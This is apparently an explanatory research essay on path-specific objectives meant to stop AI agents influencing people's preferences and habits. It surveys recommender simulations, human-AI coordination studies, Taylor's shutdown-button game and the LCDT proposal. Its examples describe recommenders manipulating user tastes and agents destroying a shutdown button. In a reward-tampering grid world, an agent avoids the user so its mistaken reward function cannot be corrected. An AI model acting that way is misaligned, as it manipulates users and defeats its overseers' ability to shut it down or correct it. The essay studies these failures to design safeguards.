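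### The recommender experiment

The largest test of the path-specific objective in Farquhar and colleagues' paper uses a simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues built to study such effects. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, it draws users according to their loyalty to the platform, and the recommender picks an article type for each. The user clicks with a probability equal to their interest in that type of article. A click makes that type of user more loyal, so they appear more often. Seeing an article also increases the user's interest in that type of article, so tastes drift somewhat whatever the recommender does.

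The recommender is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It learns by gradient descent, in which each step adjusts the network slightly to reduce its errors. Over 2,000 steps, population-based training replaces the weakest networks every 10 steps. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, and they compared ordinary selection with three baselines:

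- **Fixed state:** users keep the interests they had at the start.
- **Policy baseline:** interests develop as they would under a recommender that picks articles at random.
- **State baseline:** each user's favourite article type becomes slightly more popular with them at each step.

Averaged over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in interests compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15% to training time. Interests still drifted, though. Even random recommendations cause some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they show people the same topics more often.

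The experiment does not test whether an agent can plan around uninfluenced people with little loss of accuracy, because the counterfactual users entered only the score that decided which networks survived. For the fixed baseline, for example, the researchers set users' interests to their initial values when they calculated that score, but they do not describe doing so in the gradient learning. In Krueger and colleagues' original setup, which the researchers largely kept, the network learns to predict the articles that users actually select.

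So the networks apparently kept learning from real clicks, including those of users whose interests had already changed. Gradient descent fitted the networks to current users, while selection favoured the networks that would have suited the counterfactual users. A network could therefore correct for past shifts, which a planner relying on the counterfactual person could not do. It also predicted only what each user would like now, so it did not have to plan a sequence of posts in which later clicks depended on earlier ones.

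The experiment is evidence that a counterfactual selection score can weaken the pressure towards changing people without making a short-sighted recommender less accurate. It provides little evidence about how well a full planner would perform if it chose whole plans using false predictions. It probably does not test projecting afresh either, because the fixed baseline starts from the users' initial interests, and the description of the other two baselines suggests that the researchers computed those interests separately from how the real users developed.

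### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues had already tried to remove the incentive in this simulation with a method they call context swapping. They train $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If one learner changes its environment in a way that brings a later benefit, the next learner to arrive receives it. The first learner gains no advantage over the others, so selection does not favour it. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

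In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar prediction task, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of learners with no outer selection. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked for the simple learner, which no longer had any runs where it cooperated most of the time.

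In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or extent of drift when the researchers combined it with population-based training. They used 20 copies and selected every 10 steps, so the learners were not returning to the same copy too soon. The method failed to help because the copies diverged. All 20 began with the same users, but different recommendations gradually gave each copy its own mix of interests and loyalties, so a network that suited the users in one copy could be wrong for those in the next. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method was not appropriate for an environment like this, where the best behaviour can come to differ between copies.

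Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a restricted kind of policy baseline, in which the other copies serve as counterfactual worlds. This explains why swapping gets worse over many steps. The users a learner meets are free of its own recent influence, but other recommenders have been changing them since the start, and nothing brings them back in line with the users the learner has just left. Restarting each counterfactual from the present would prevent this divergence. Swapping also weakens the incentive to influence users without removing it, because learners eventually return to copies they have visited before.

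In Farquhar and colleagues' own runs, context swapping looked effective at first. The constant change of users slowed learning, and the poorer recommendations caused less drift. Later, the variety helped the networks generalise and become more accurate, and drift increased. Anyone who ended the evaluation early would have mistaken slow learning for a successful safeguard.

### Estimating someone who never existed

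To simulate the counterfactual person, designers need to know how that person would have developed. A control group that receives the baseline recommender can show how similar users develop on average. But over more than one time step, even a perfect experiment generally cannot provide all the information the path-specific objective requires.

The difficulty arises when one variable affects the score both through a path that counts and through a path that the designers have cut. Suppose a recommender's posts make a user visit seven times a week instead of three. The extra visits lead directly to more clicks, which count. They also change the user's tastes, and the further clicks caused by that change must not count. To calculate the score, the designers need the clicks of someone who visits seven times a week but has the tastes they would have developed by visiting three times. No real user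 can be in that position, because the same person cannot visit both seven times and three times in the same week.

Comparing two experimental groups does not solve this. One group shows what happens with seven visits and the other what happens with three, but neither shows how the two outcomes are related in the same person. The users who respond most strongly to extra visits might also be those whose tastes would have changed most without them. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl that identifies this pattern as the obstacle. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the pattern appears at the robust state right after the agent's first action, because that state affects both later rewards and later delicate states. Effects over a single step do not have this problem.

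Designers can avoid the obstacle by assuming more about how people work. In a simulation they can stipulate that the chance factors behind the different outcomes are independent, and under milder assumptions they can sometimes bound the effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a poor estimate removes the incentive, as long as it does not depend on the agent's action. However, a poor estimate makes the forecast less accurate, which can lead the agent to a worse plan.

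Carroll and colleagues use such assumptions to predict how a recommender will change users' preferences. They train a model on the lists of items users saw and their choices from them. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history, then predicts their next click using an assumed rule for how people choose. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the model simulates a choice from that recommender's list, adds it to the history and repeats. In simulated tests, this method predicted changes in preferences almost as well as one that used the true rules for how preferences change.

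The method relies on knowing how preferences lead to choices, and on past users having met a wide enough variety of recommenders. It uses random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, because every user in the records had one. The choice of anchor affects how long the simulation must run. Projecting from the present requires a simulation only as long as the plan, but a copy that runs from the start must cover the whole time since deployment, and an early simulated click that is wrong affects all the later ones.

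If the agent plans around the person as they were at the start, designers don't need a simulation, but they do need a record of what that person was like. In the discussion under *Counterfactual control incentives*, Holtman doubts that they could build an accurate record from a single user's clicks. Real recommenders pool clicks from many users and sort people into interest groups, which makes it very hard to separate a user's original opinions from those formed after seeing the recommendations.

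Even with a large amount of data, an agent can also base its model of the uninfluenced person on unrepresentative people. In Armstrong and Gorman's mace example, the agent may have to rely on the few players who lose to a mace without coming to overrate it. One might be an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then plan for all its players as if they shared the artist's taste.

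Holding the person at their present state avoids these reconstruction problems, because that person exists and the agent can observe them. But designers still have to measure the delicate state, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

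## Miscoordination between the agent and the actual person

An agent that models a person as they were at the start of deployment can choose an action that no longer suits them. Miscoordination occurs when the agent picks an action that suits the counterfactual person's response, but the actual person responds differently and another available action would have worked better with them. A false forecast therefore causes miscoordination only if it changes what the agent does.

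### A draft that nobody checks

Here is a constructed example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An assistant drafts letters for a user. Each draft contains a serious error with probability 0.1, and an error costs 50 if nobody catches it. The assistant can check a draft itself at a cost of 2, or leave that to the user, who checks with probability $c$. Suppose that a check always finds the error and that the user can't tell whether the assistant has already checked. Leaving the check to the user then costs, on average,

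$$0.1 \times 50 \times (1 - c) = 5(1 - c).$$

This is less than 2 when $c$ is above 0.6, so the assistant should leave the check to a user who checks more than 60% of drafts and do the check itself otherwise.

The delicate state is the user's habit of checking the assistant's drafts. The designers want to protect it because an assistant that took its influence on the habit into account could save itself work by frightening the user into checking every draft. They therefore give the assistant a path-specific objective and freeze their model of the user at the start of deployment, when the user checked nine drafts in ten. Since then, most checks have found nothing wrong, and the user has grown used to good drafts and now checks only about three in ten.

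| Person | Chance of checking | Cost if the assistant leaves the check | Cost if the assistant checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Actual | 0.3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The assistant leaves the check to the user because its model gives an expected loss of 0.5, with one letter in a hundred going out with a serious error. But the user leaves most checks to the assistant because its drafts have seemed reliable. As a result, seven letters in a hundred go out with a serious error, and the actual expected loss is 3.5.

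The realised loss is 3 higher than the forecast, but only half of that comes from miscoordination. An assistant with a correct model of this user would check the draft itself and incur a loss of 2. That is still 1.5 more than the forecast, because a user who checks less helps less. The other 1.5 comes from choosing the wrong action. Experiments also have to separate these two parts. If an agent does worse with real people than with its model of them, it may have chosen badly, or people may be harder to work with than the model. Researchers can tell which by comparing it with an agent that plans for the right person.

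The mistake depends on the anchor. If the designers made a new projection from the user's present habits, the assistant would use 0.3 and check this draft. A plan covering many drafts could still go wrong as the habit kept changing.

### When the gap does no harm

The gap in the probability that the user will check a draft is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. It would be zero if the user's employer required a signed check of every letter and the user complied nine times in ten, no matter how much they had come to trust the drafts.

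A gap between the two versions of the person does no harm when the same action is best for both, as with the less persuasive panda post. If the user's checking had slipped only from 0.9 to 0.7, leaving the check would lead to a loss of 1.5. That is three times the predicted 0.5, but still smaller than the loss from doing the check.

Whether the assistant chooses wrongly also depends on the stakes. With checking rates of 0.9 for the counterfactual user and 0.3 for the actual one, it does so only if the loss from an uncaught error is between about 29 and 200. Below 29, a check isn't worth 2 even with the actual user. Above 200, the assistant checks even for the counterfactual user, because a one-in-ten chance that the user misses the error is enough to justify a check. Between those limits, the loss from miscoordination grows with the stakes, from nothing to almost 12 per draft. A designer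 therefore can't assume that miscoordination does the most harm in the most serious decisions.

Miscoordination can also mean that the user and the assistant both do the same job. If an embarrassing mistake made a careless user suspicious, raising $c$ from 0.3 to 0.9, an assistant that still assumed 0.3 would keep doing a check itself at a loss of 2, although leaving it to the user would bring a loss of only 0.5.

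### Cooks who expect a different partner

Researchers have experimented for years with agents that have wrong models of their human partners, but none of those agents had a path-specific objective. They mispredicted people because they had learned from the wrong partners or made the wrong assumptions. From these experiments, we can estimate how much a wrong model harms coordination, but not how wrong a path-specific agent's model would become.

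*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an early and influential study, begins with a small game in which an agent is harmed by overestimating a partner but not by overestimating an opponent. In the cooperative version, the agent and a person share one score. The agent goes left, expecting a good reply that would earn them 8, but the person replies badly and they get 1, the worst result in the game. In the competitive version, the agent prepares for its opponent's best move and expects 3, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7.

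The main experiments use a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings in two, and trained a separate model on each half to imitate the players. One model was available for training agents. The other, the "proxy human", stood in for a real person during testing.

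Agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves, or with a small population of other agents, scored very well with those partners and much worse with the proxy human. They had trouble matching even an agent that merely imitated human play. Agents trained with the imitation model did far better. To find the score achievable with the proxy, the researchers also trained an agent directly with it. That agent scored lower than the self-trained agents did with their own copies, so part of the self-trained agents' shortfall comes from the proxy being a weaker player. The rest, between the achievable score and what they scored with the proxy, comes from having trained with the wrong partner.

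One of their failures closely resembles the unchecked draft. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-trained agents had learned to use only the top one, so they waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

The planning experiments are more relevant to path-specific agents, because a planner works out its actions from an explicit model of its partner. These experiments covered only two kitchens because they required so much computation. One planner assumed that its partner would carry out the other half of the best joint plan, and it replanned after each move. Its score dropped sharply when it was paired with the proxy human, largely, it seems, because it expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible. Replanning couldn't fix this, because each new plan assumed the same ideal partner.

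Another planner did well when it had the exact model of the proxy human. When it had the other imitation model, fitted to different games from the same pool, it often got stuck in a loop with its partner for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. So even a fairly realistic model can produce very bad plans. The set-up caused some of these failures. To keep planning manageable, the researchers made every player choose its moves deterministically, so nothing broke the loops.

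Carroll and colleagues then paired their learned agents with 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 unusable or uncooperative games. With those games included, it still beat the population-trained agent, but its lead over the self-trained agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

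The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers suspect this is because real people adapt. For instance, players learned to keep out of a corner that the self-trained agent kept walking through. A person's adjustment can thus hide the agent's mistake. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) supports the idea that people are unusually good at adapting. In a game of 110 cards, human players were the only group whose success rose consistently over the game with all five types of partner. No individual AI model improved consistently with more than one type. In the drafting example, a user who discovered that errors were getting through would probably start checking again, but by then some letters would have gone out.

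A rival explanation for the Overcooked results is that a self-trained agent may fail with people because they lead it into situations it has never seen, regardless of what it expects them to do. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested it by also training agents on situations that unfamiliar partners might create, and concluded that the failures are largely due to a lack of experience with such situations. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) also supports this explanation. In an experiment much like one the 2019 study had proposed, an agent trained across a vast number of kitchens, instead of with many partners, cooperated better with people than a population-trained agent did.

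This makes the 2019 results for learned agents weaker evidence about wrong expectations. It matters less for the planners, which plan from whatever situation they are in and still did badly with the wrong model. The planner results are therefore more relevant, but they come from only two kitchens and a simulated human.

### Agents that adjust to their partner

Later teamwork studies tested agents that infer what kind of partner they have. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams scored significantly higher with the agent that inferred its partner's strategy than with either of the other two. People also trusted it more, and felt the team worked more smoothly, than with one of the other agents, which was trained to play well against a fixed population.

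*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) found a larger advantage, with teams of a person and an agent that adapted to its partner's behaviour earning 22% to 47% more than teams with a competing agent. Neither study isolates the effect of a better partner model, because the agents also differed in how they learned to play. A fair comparison would test the same agent with each of two models of the same person and change nothing else.

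A correct model may not be enough either. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) defines a "belief-action gap" as how often an agent estimates its teammate's skill correctly, or confidently enough, but still chooses an action that is outdated, duplicates the teammate's work or is incompatible with it. An assistant could similarly record that its user now checks three drafts in ten and still leave the checking to them. In a language-model agent this would be a failure to act on its estimate, whereas a path-specific agent with an old anchor would do it by design.

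### Real customers and simulated ones

Developers of AI agents often train and test them with simulated users, usually language models playing customers. Comparing an agent's performance with simulated and real users shows how well it does when people differ from the users it was prepared for.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. The people and the simulators played the customers in 165 tasks, with the same agent throughout. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the information at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, a widely used simulator, were short, compared with 29% of people's.

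The error can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) sorted 18 retail tasks by how often an agent completed them with a simulated user. Tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation had a 39% success rate with people in the United States, while tasks that the agent never completed in simulation had a 30.8% success rate. The second result probably overstates how much the simulation underestimated the agent, because the study chose tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those failures would have been bad luck. The simulation's average error across difficulty levels was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

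Even a success in simulation can be misleading. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of successful runs, the simulated user had broken the rules it was supposed to follow.

These comparisons measure how far a forecast is from reality, which corresponds to the whole difference of 3 in the drafting example. They don't show how much of that difference a better-prepared agent could recover. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Small agents were trained with simulated users who explained everything clearly, then tested with about 40% of the users' sentences hidden. On one benchmark, their success rate fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. Agents trained with sentences hidden did no better under the same conditions, at 39.2%. On a second benchmark, the agents trained with clear users succeeded 74.6% of the time when sentences were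 hidden, and those trained with hidden sentences succeeded 74.8% of the time.

With the standard training method, preparing for the right partner recovered almost none of the loss. Success on the second benchmark rose to 81.5% when the researchers had the agent write down what it still needed from the user and used those notes to judge its individual steps. Most of the loss had looked like an unavoidable result of a less informative user, but some of it could be avoided once the agent learned how to make use of the right partner.

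Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how training with the wrong partner affects an assistant's work with real people. They trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users, including a language model told to play a user and a simulator that had learned from real users' messages to chatbots. They then had 283 people compare the assistants in writing tasks.

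Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model. The two trained assistants differed only in their simulated user, so the 57.3% figure is good evidence that preparing for the wrong person leads to worse choices as well as optimistic forecasts.

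The harm also depended on the task. On a separate benchmark drawn from real conversations, the assistant trained with the realistic simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on a task with a correct answer depends mostly on solving the problem, whereas success in creative writing depends on responding to what the user wants. As in the harmless cases of the drafting example, a wrong model of the person does little harm when the best action is the same whoever is asking.

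### Handing decisions to people

The drafting assistant's choice resembles a machine learning problem called learning to defer, in which a system decides for each case whether to answer or pass it to a human expert. The best rule is again a threshold, under which the system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer.

Most such systems assume that the expert's reliability is constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead lets the expert's chance of being right depend on time. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A system that has learned only the expert's average reliability will defer too often to a tired radiologist and too rarely to a fresh one. Mou and colleagues gave their system a memory of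 how the expert had done on recent cases. In tests on image recognition, chest X-rays and hate speech, it consistently beat systems that assume constant reliability, though the experts were simulated.

Fatigue of this sort creates a gap only if the system itself caused it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, studied one way a system can make people less reliable. They first showed that systems trained on lopsided data defer a lopsided selection of cases to people. In one chest X-ray collection, the rarer class made up only about 3% of the training scans. Three systems that each deferred about a tenth of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of the scans in that class. The researchers then had 226 people classify 150 galaxy images each. Some saw an even mix of two types, and others saw mostly one type.

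People who saw a very uneven mix were less accurate on whichever type they saw most. Follow-up analyses suggest that they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up. A system that estimated these people's accuracy from a balanced set of images would therefore overestimate it for the cases it sent them. As in the drafting example, the system's own behaviour would make people less reliable than its model predicts. The study did not test whether a system with the outdated estimate would defer the wrong cases, so it does not show that this change in people leads to miscoordination.

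### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have paired a path-specific agent with human partners. The closest are the ice-cream world and the recommender simulation of Farquhar and colleagues, but neither gives the agent and a person a shared task that both could leave undone.

The losses in the other experiments are not a direct substitute for the missing result, because a self-trained cook is wrong about people from the first move and in many ways at once. A good model of the counterfactual person is wrong only about what the agent has changed. It should therefore cause little trouble at first, and later only where those changes affect a response that the agent relies on. A direct test would give the same assistant to two groups of real users and let it change their habits as they work. The assistant would plan with the checking rate measured at the start for one group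 and with the current rate for the other. The difference in uncaught errors and wasted checks between the groups would measure the miscoordination due to past shifts.

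## Wasted, self-undoing and incoherent plans

A false prediction about a person can damage a plan in more ways than it can damage a single choice, because a plan combines many choices. A wasted plan would work in some possible world, but not in the actual one. A self-undoing plan relies on later steps that the agent will abandon. An incoherent plan comes from a model that matches no possible world, so its forecast would be wrong in any situation. One plan can have several of these faults.

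### The shutdown button

An early relative of the path-specific objective produces wasted plans in a very simple setting. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) formalises Chris Olah's idea that an agent should maximise some quantity while ignoring what its action does through one channel, such as a shutdown button. Farquhar and colleagues present their objective as a generalisation of Taylor's. The designers choose the baseline in their version, whereas Taylor's agent uses its own policy.

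Let $d$ be the agent's policy, which may be random, and let $d'$ be an alternative it is considering. The agent scores the alternative by

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

Here $B$ is the state of the button, $C$ is the outcome and $U$ is its utility. The button responds to an action $A$ drawn from the present policy, but the outcome follows from a separate action $A'$ drawn from the alternative. The symbol $do$ means that a variable is set from outside the model, so its value is not evidence about its causes. A policy is optimal if no alternative scores higher than the policy itself.

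Taylor first applies this to a game with a single move:

| Action | Does anyone press the button? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, so making 10 paperclips would be better. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, so shutting down would be better. The agent therefore has to choose between the two at random, with equal probability. The button is then pressed half the time, so each action has a forecast value of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

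The realised value is 0, because nobody has pressed the button whenever the agent shuts down and makes no paperclips, and someone presses it whenever the agent makes paperclips, so they don't count. The agent wrongly treats the press as independent of what it does. It is right about how often people press the button, so a designer who checked only that frequency would find no error.

### Ten steps and eight paperclips

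The longer version of the game has ten steps. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. A human presses the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it, and the agent can see whether the human has pressed it. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody ever presses the button, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if someone does.

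Taylor suggested that the agent could make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shut down. That gives a forecast value of 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5. But someone pointed out in the discussion that the agent could do better by looking at the button. It could make eight paperclips, shut down if it sees a press, and otherwise make two more, for a forecast value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

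Stuart Armstrong then worked out a solution that allows for this. Pressing or destroying the button only uses up a step, because the agent assumes it can't affect whether a press occurs. This leaves eleven policies to consider, one for each number of paperclips $n$ from 0 to 10. In each, the agent makes $n$ paperclips and then shuts down, or shuts down earlier if it sees that the human has pressed the button.

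Let $p$ be the probability of a press after the eighth paperclip. The forecast values are:

- $n(1-p) + (10-n)p$ for any $n$ up to 8, which is $10p$ when $n = 0$;
- $9(1-p) + 2p = 9 - 7p$ for $n = 9$;
- $10(1-p) + 2p = 10 - 8p$ for $n = 10$.

The agent's choice must also produce the value of $p$ that the agent assumed. If $p$ is below 5/9, making ten paperclips has the highest forecast value. But an agent that always tries to make ten always reaches eight, so the human always presses the button and $p$ is 1. If $p$ is above 5/9, shutting down at once is best, but then the human never presses the button and $p$ is 0. Only $p = 5/9$ avoids a contradiction, because the two policies are then equally good ($10p = 10 - 8p$).

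The agent therefore tries to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9. Both policies have a forecast value of 50/9, or about 5.6. In reality, when it tries to make ten, the human presses the button after the eighth and the agent shuts down for the last two steps, which is worth 2. When it shuts down at once, there is no press and there are no paperclips, which is worth 0. The realised value is

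$$\tfrac{5}{9} \times 2 + \tfrac{4}{9} \times 0 = \tfrac{10}{9} \approx 1.1.$$

The actual human responds to the number of paperclips, so neither shutting down at once nor trying for ten suits them. Shutting down at once would make sense if the human were going to press the button whatever the agent did, and trying for ten would make sense if they were never going to press it.

An ordinary agent would get 9, either by destroying the button and then making paperclips or by pressing the button itself and then shutting down. The objective rules out both plans, as its designers intended, but it also rules out making seven paperclips and stopping, which would get 7 without touching the button. Stopping at seven is worthwhile only because it keeps the human from pressing the button, and the objective doesn't count that benefit.

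A baseline that the designers choose in advance doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong proposes this in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, and a reply there objects that if the baseline is a policy of random actions under which humans would not press the button, the agent will be confident that nobody will press it and so won't look. In the ten-step game, such an agent would forecast 10 and keep making paperclips after the press. It would never shut down, so its realised value would be 0.

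### Twenty drafts

The assistant that drafts letters can make the same kind of mistake when it plans several drafts ahead. The costs are the same as before: 2 for its own check, and $5(1-c)$ on average for leaving the check to the user. Suppose that the user's habit weakens steadily as drafts arrive. After $t$ drafts, the probability that they check the next one is

$$c = 0.9 \times 0.95^t.$$

The user can't tell whether the assistant has checked a draft, so the habit weakens at the same rate either way. After four drafts, $c$ is about 0.73. Suppose the assistant must now decide who will check the next 20 drafts, perhaps because it has to reserve time for its own checks. Its designers model the counterfactual person by starting from the user as they are now and assuming the habit stays at its current level.

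At that level, leaving a draft to the user costs about 1.33, so the forecast for all 20 is about 27. Checking them all would cost 40, so the assistant leaves them all to the user. The actual user checks less and less, and the realised cost is

$$\sum_{t=4}^{23} 5\left(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95^t\right) \approx 53.$$

The assistant's plan turns out worse than if the assistant had checked every draft itself. On average, about one serious error gets through, twice as many as the assistant forecast. This is a wasted plan because a user's checking could stay at 73%, for example if an employer insisted on regular checks.

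If the assistant instead makes a new plan at every draft, it leaves the next four to the user while $c$ falls from 0.73 to 0.63. At the following draft, $c$ is just below the threshold of 0.6, so the assistant checks that draft and the other 15.

| How the assistant handles the 20 drafts | Forecast cost | Realised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves all of them to the user, as planned | 27 | 53 |
| Checks all of them itself | 40 | 40 |
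| Makes a new plan at each draft | 27 | 38 |

Replanning loses nothing here, because no decision about one draft limits the choices for the next. An assistant that correctly foresaw the decline would divide the drafts in the same way. But this assistant was wrong at the start to expect that it would leave all 20 drafts to the user. It based its forecast of 27 on that plan, then abandoned the plan after four drafts.

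### Rocks and diamonds

Abandoning a plan wastes its early steps if they were worth taking only because the later ones would follow. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function they installed mistakenly rewards rocks. A user stands on the grid and corrects the reward function if the agent passes by.

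At every step, this agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. It may therefore spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, pass the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Such behaviour, in which later choices contradict earlier ones, is called time-inconsistent.

An agent that foresees the change can avoid the wasted work, but not in a way its designers would like. Collecting diamonds later would be a loss by its current reward function, so it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken reward function and goes on collecting rocks. Another agent might plan on the false assumption that it will control all its later actions and never see a new reward function. Because of this mistake, it neither avoids the user nor tampers with its reward function, and it ends up collecting diamonds, as its designers wanted.

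A designer may make this choice without noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the choice can depend on the learning algorithm. Some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of an action from the action the agent takes next, may naturally take later changes into account. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, may naturally ignore them.

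The discussion of Taylor's button raises a similar problem. One suggestion was that the agent should update its estimate of how likely a press is as evidence comes in, so that it would watch the button when a press seemed likely. The concern was that this would not be stable, because an agent that now treats the button as independent of its conduct may see its later updates as mistakes, and may want to alter itself to keep its present estimate.

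### How a path-specific agent mispredicts itself

Unlike the agent in the grid, whose goal changes, an agent with a path-specific objective keeps its goal. But it can still be wrong about its own later actions, because those actions will respond to the actual person.

The policy $\pi$ that the agent assumes for its later decisions takes both the robust state $S$ and the delicate state $Z$ as inputs. Farquhar and colleagues put the baseline value of $Z$ into every calculation that uses it, and that includes these later decisions. At time $t$, the agent therefore predicts that its next action will be

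$$\hat A_{t+1} = \pi(S_{t+1}, \bar Z_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar Z_{t+1}$ describes the counterfactual person. When the next step comes, the agent observes the actual person and does

$$A_{t+1} = \pi(S_{t+1}, Z_{t+1}).$$

The two actions can differ even if the agent knows its own policy perfectly, because it applies the policy to the person as they would have been without its influence, instead of the person it will actually face. The robust state is the same in both expressions, since it depends only on the present state and the agent's current action. But if the two actions differ, the robust states that follow can differ too, and the forecast can drift further from what happens.

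The drafting assistant's policy is to leave checking to the user when $c$ is above 0.6. At the fourth draft, it applies this policy to a user who always checks 73% of the time, and predicts that it will leave every draft to them. Four drafts later, it applies the policy to the actual user and starts checking drafts itself.

In the ice-cream world, this mistake makes the forecast too low. The agent that makes random moves earns 1.43 but forecasts only 1, because it expects to take the long path even after an accident has cleared the short one.

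The same mistake can lead to bad investments. Suppose the drafting assistant can spend 5 on a guide that saves 0.4 for every draft it leaves to the user, without changing how often the user checks. The assistant expects to leave all 20 drafts to the user, for a saving of 8, so it writes the guide. But it replans at each draft and leaves the user only seven before their checking falls too low. The total cost, including the guide, is about 41, compared with 38 if it had never written the guide.

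Designers could try to correct the forecast by letting the agent's predicted later self respond to the actual person. The agent's present action would then again be able to affect the score by changing the person, and through the person the agent's later action. The agent could therefore gain by changing the person to steer its own later behaviour. The agent that protects its liking for rocks has this kind of incentive, although it protects its reward function rather than a person's habit.

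### The burned kite

Wasted and self-undoing plans can both come from a model that describes a possible person. Some ways of removing influence produce a model that doesn't describe any possible person. The clearest example arose in a discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which proposes a rule called "lonely causal decision theory" for preventing AI systems from deceiving people. An agent that follows this rule has a causal model of the world, but before it makes a decision, it cuts the last link in every path from that decision to anyone else's. It also cuts the links to its own later decisions.

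The agent predicts other people's behaviour from a fixed estimate of how likely it is to take each action. It therefore believes that nothing it does now can change what anyone decides, so it has no reason to deceive them. A major drawback, acknowledged in the proposal, is that such an agent cannot even ask a person to open a door.

Joe Collman, a commenter on the proposal, asked what this agent would predict if it burned someone's kite. Suppose the agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite, and beforehand it puts the chance of burning the kite at 10%. The owner can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, but without a kite can only gesture. The agent's model therefore includes a 90% chance that the owner will have all three options, and the agent must keep that figure when it considers burning the kite.

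Collman saw only two ways to complete such a model. The agent could assume that burning the kite has no effect, but since almost any action changes what somebody can do later, it would have to conclude that none of its actions has any effect. Or it could accept a contradiction and be almost certain that the kite is gone but fairly certain that its owner is still flying it.

According to his objection, an agent can consistently assume that a person will ignore what it does, since this only requires the person to think strangely, but it cannot consistently assume that the person has an option they don't have.

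He also noticed that the prediction depends on how the designers draw the causal diagram. In the real world, the kite exists if and only if nobody has burned it, and also if and only if its owner could fly it. The diagram can make the kite's existence depend on either fact, and the two versions are equivalent until the agent cuts the links. After that, the model predicts that the kite is gone if its existence depends on the burning, but still there if its existence depends on what the owner can do.

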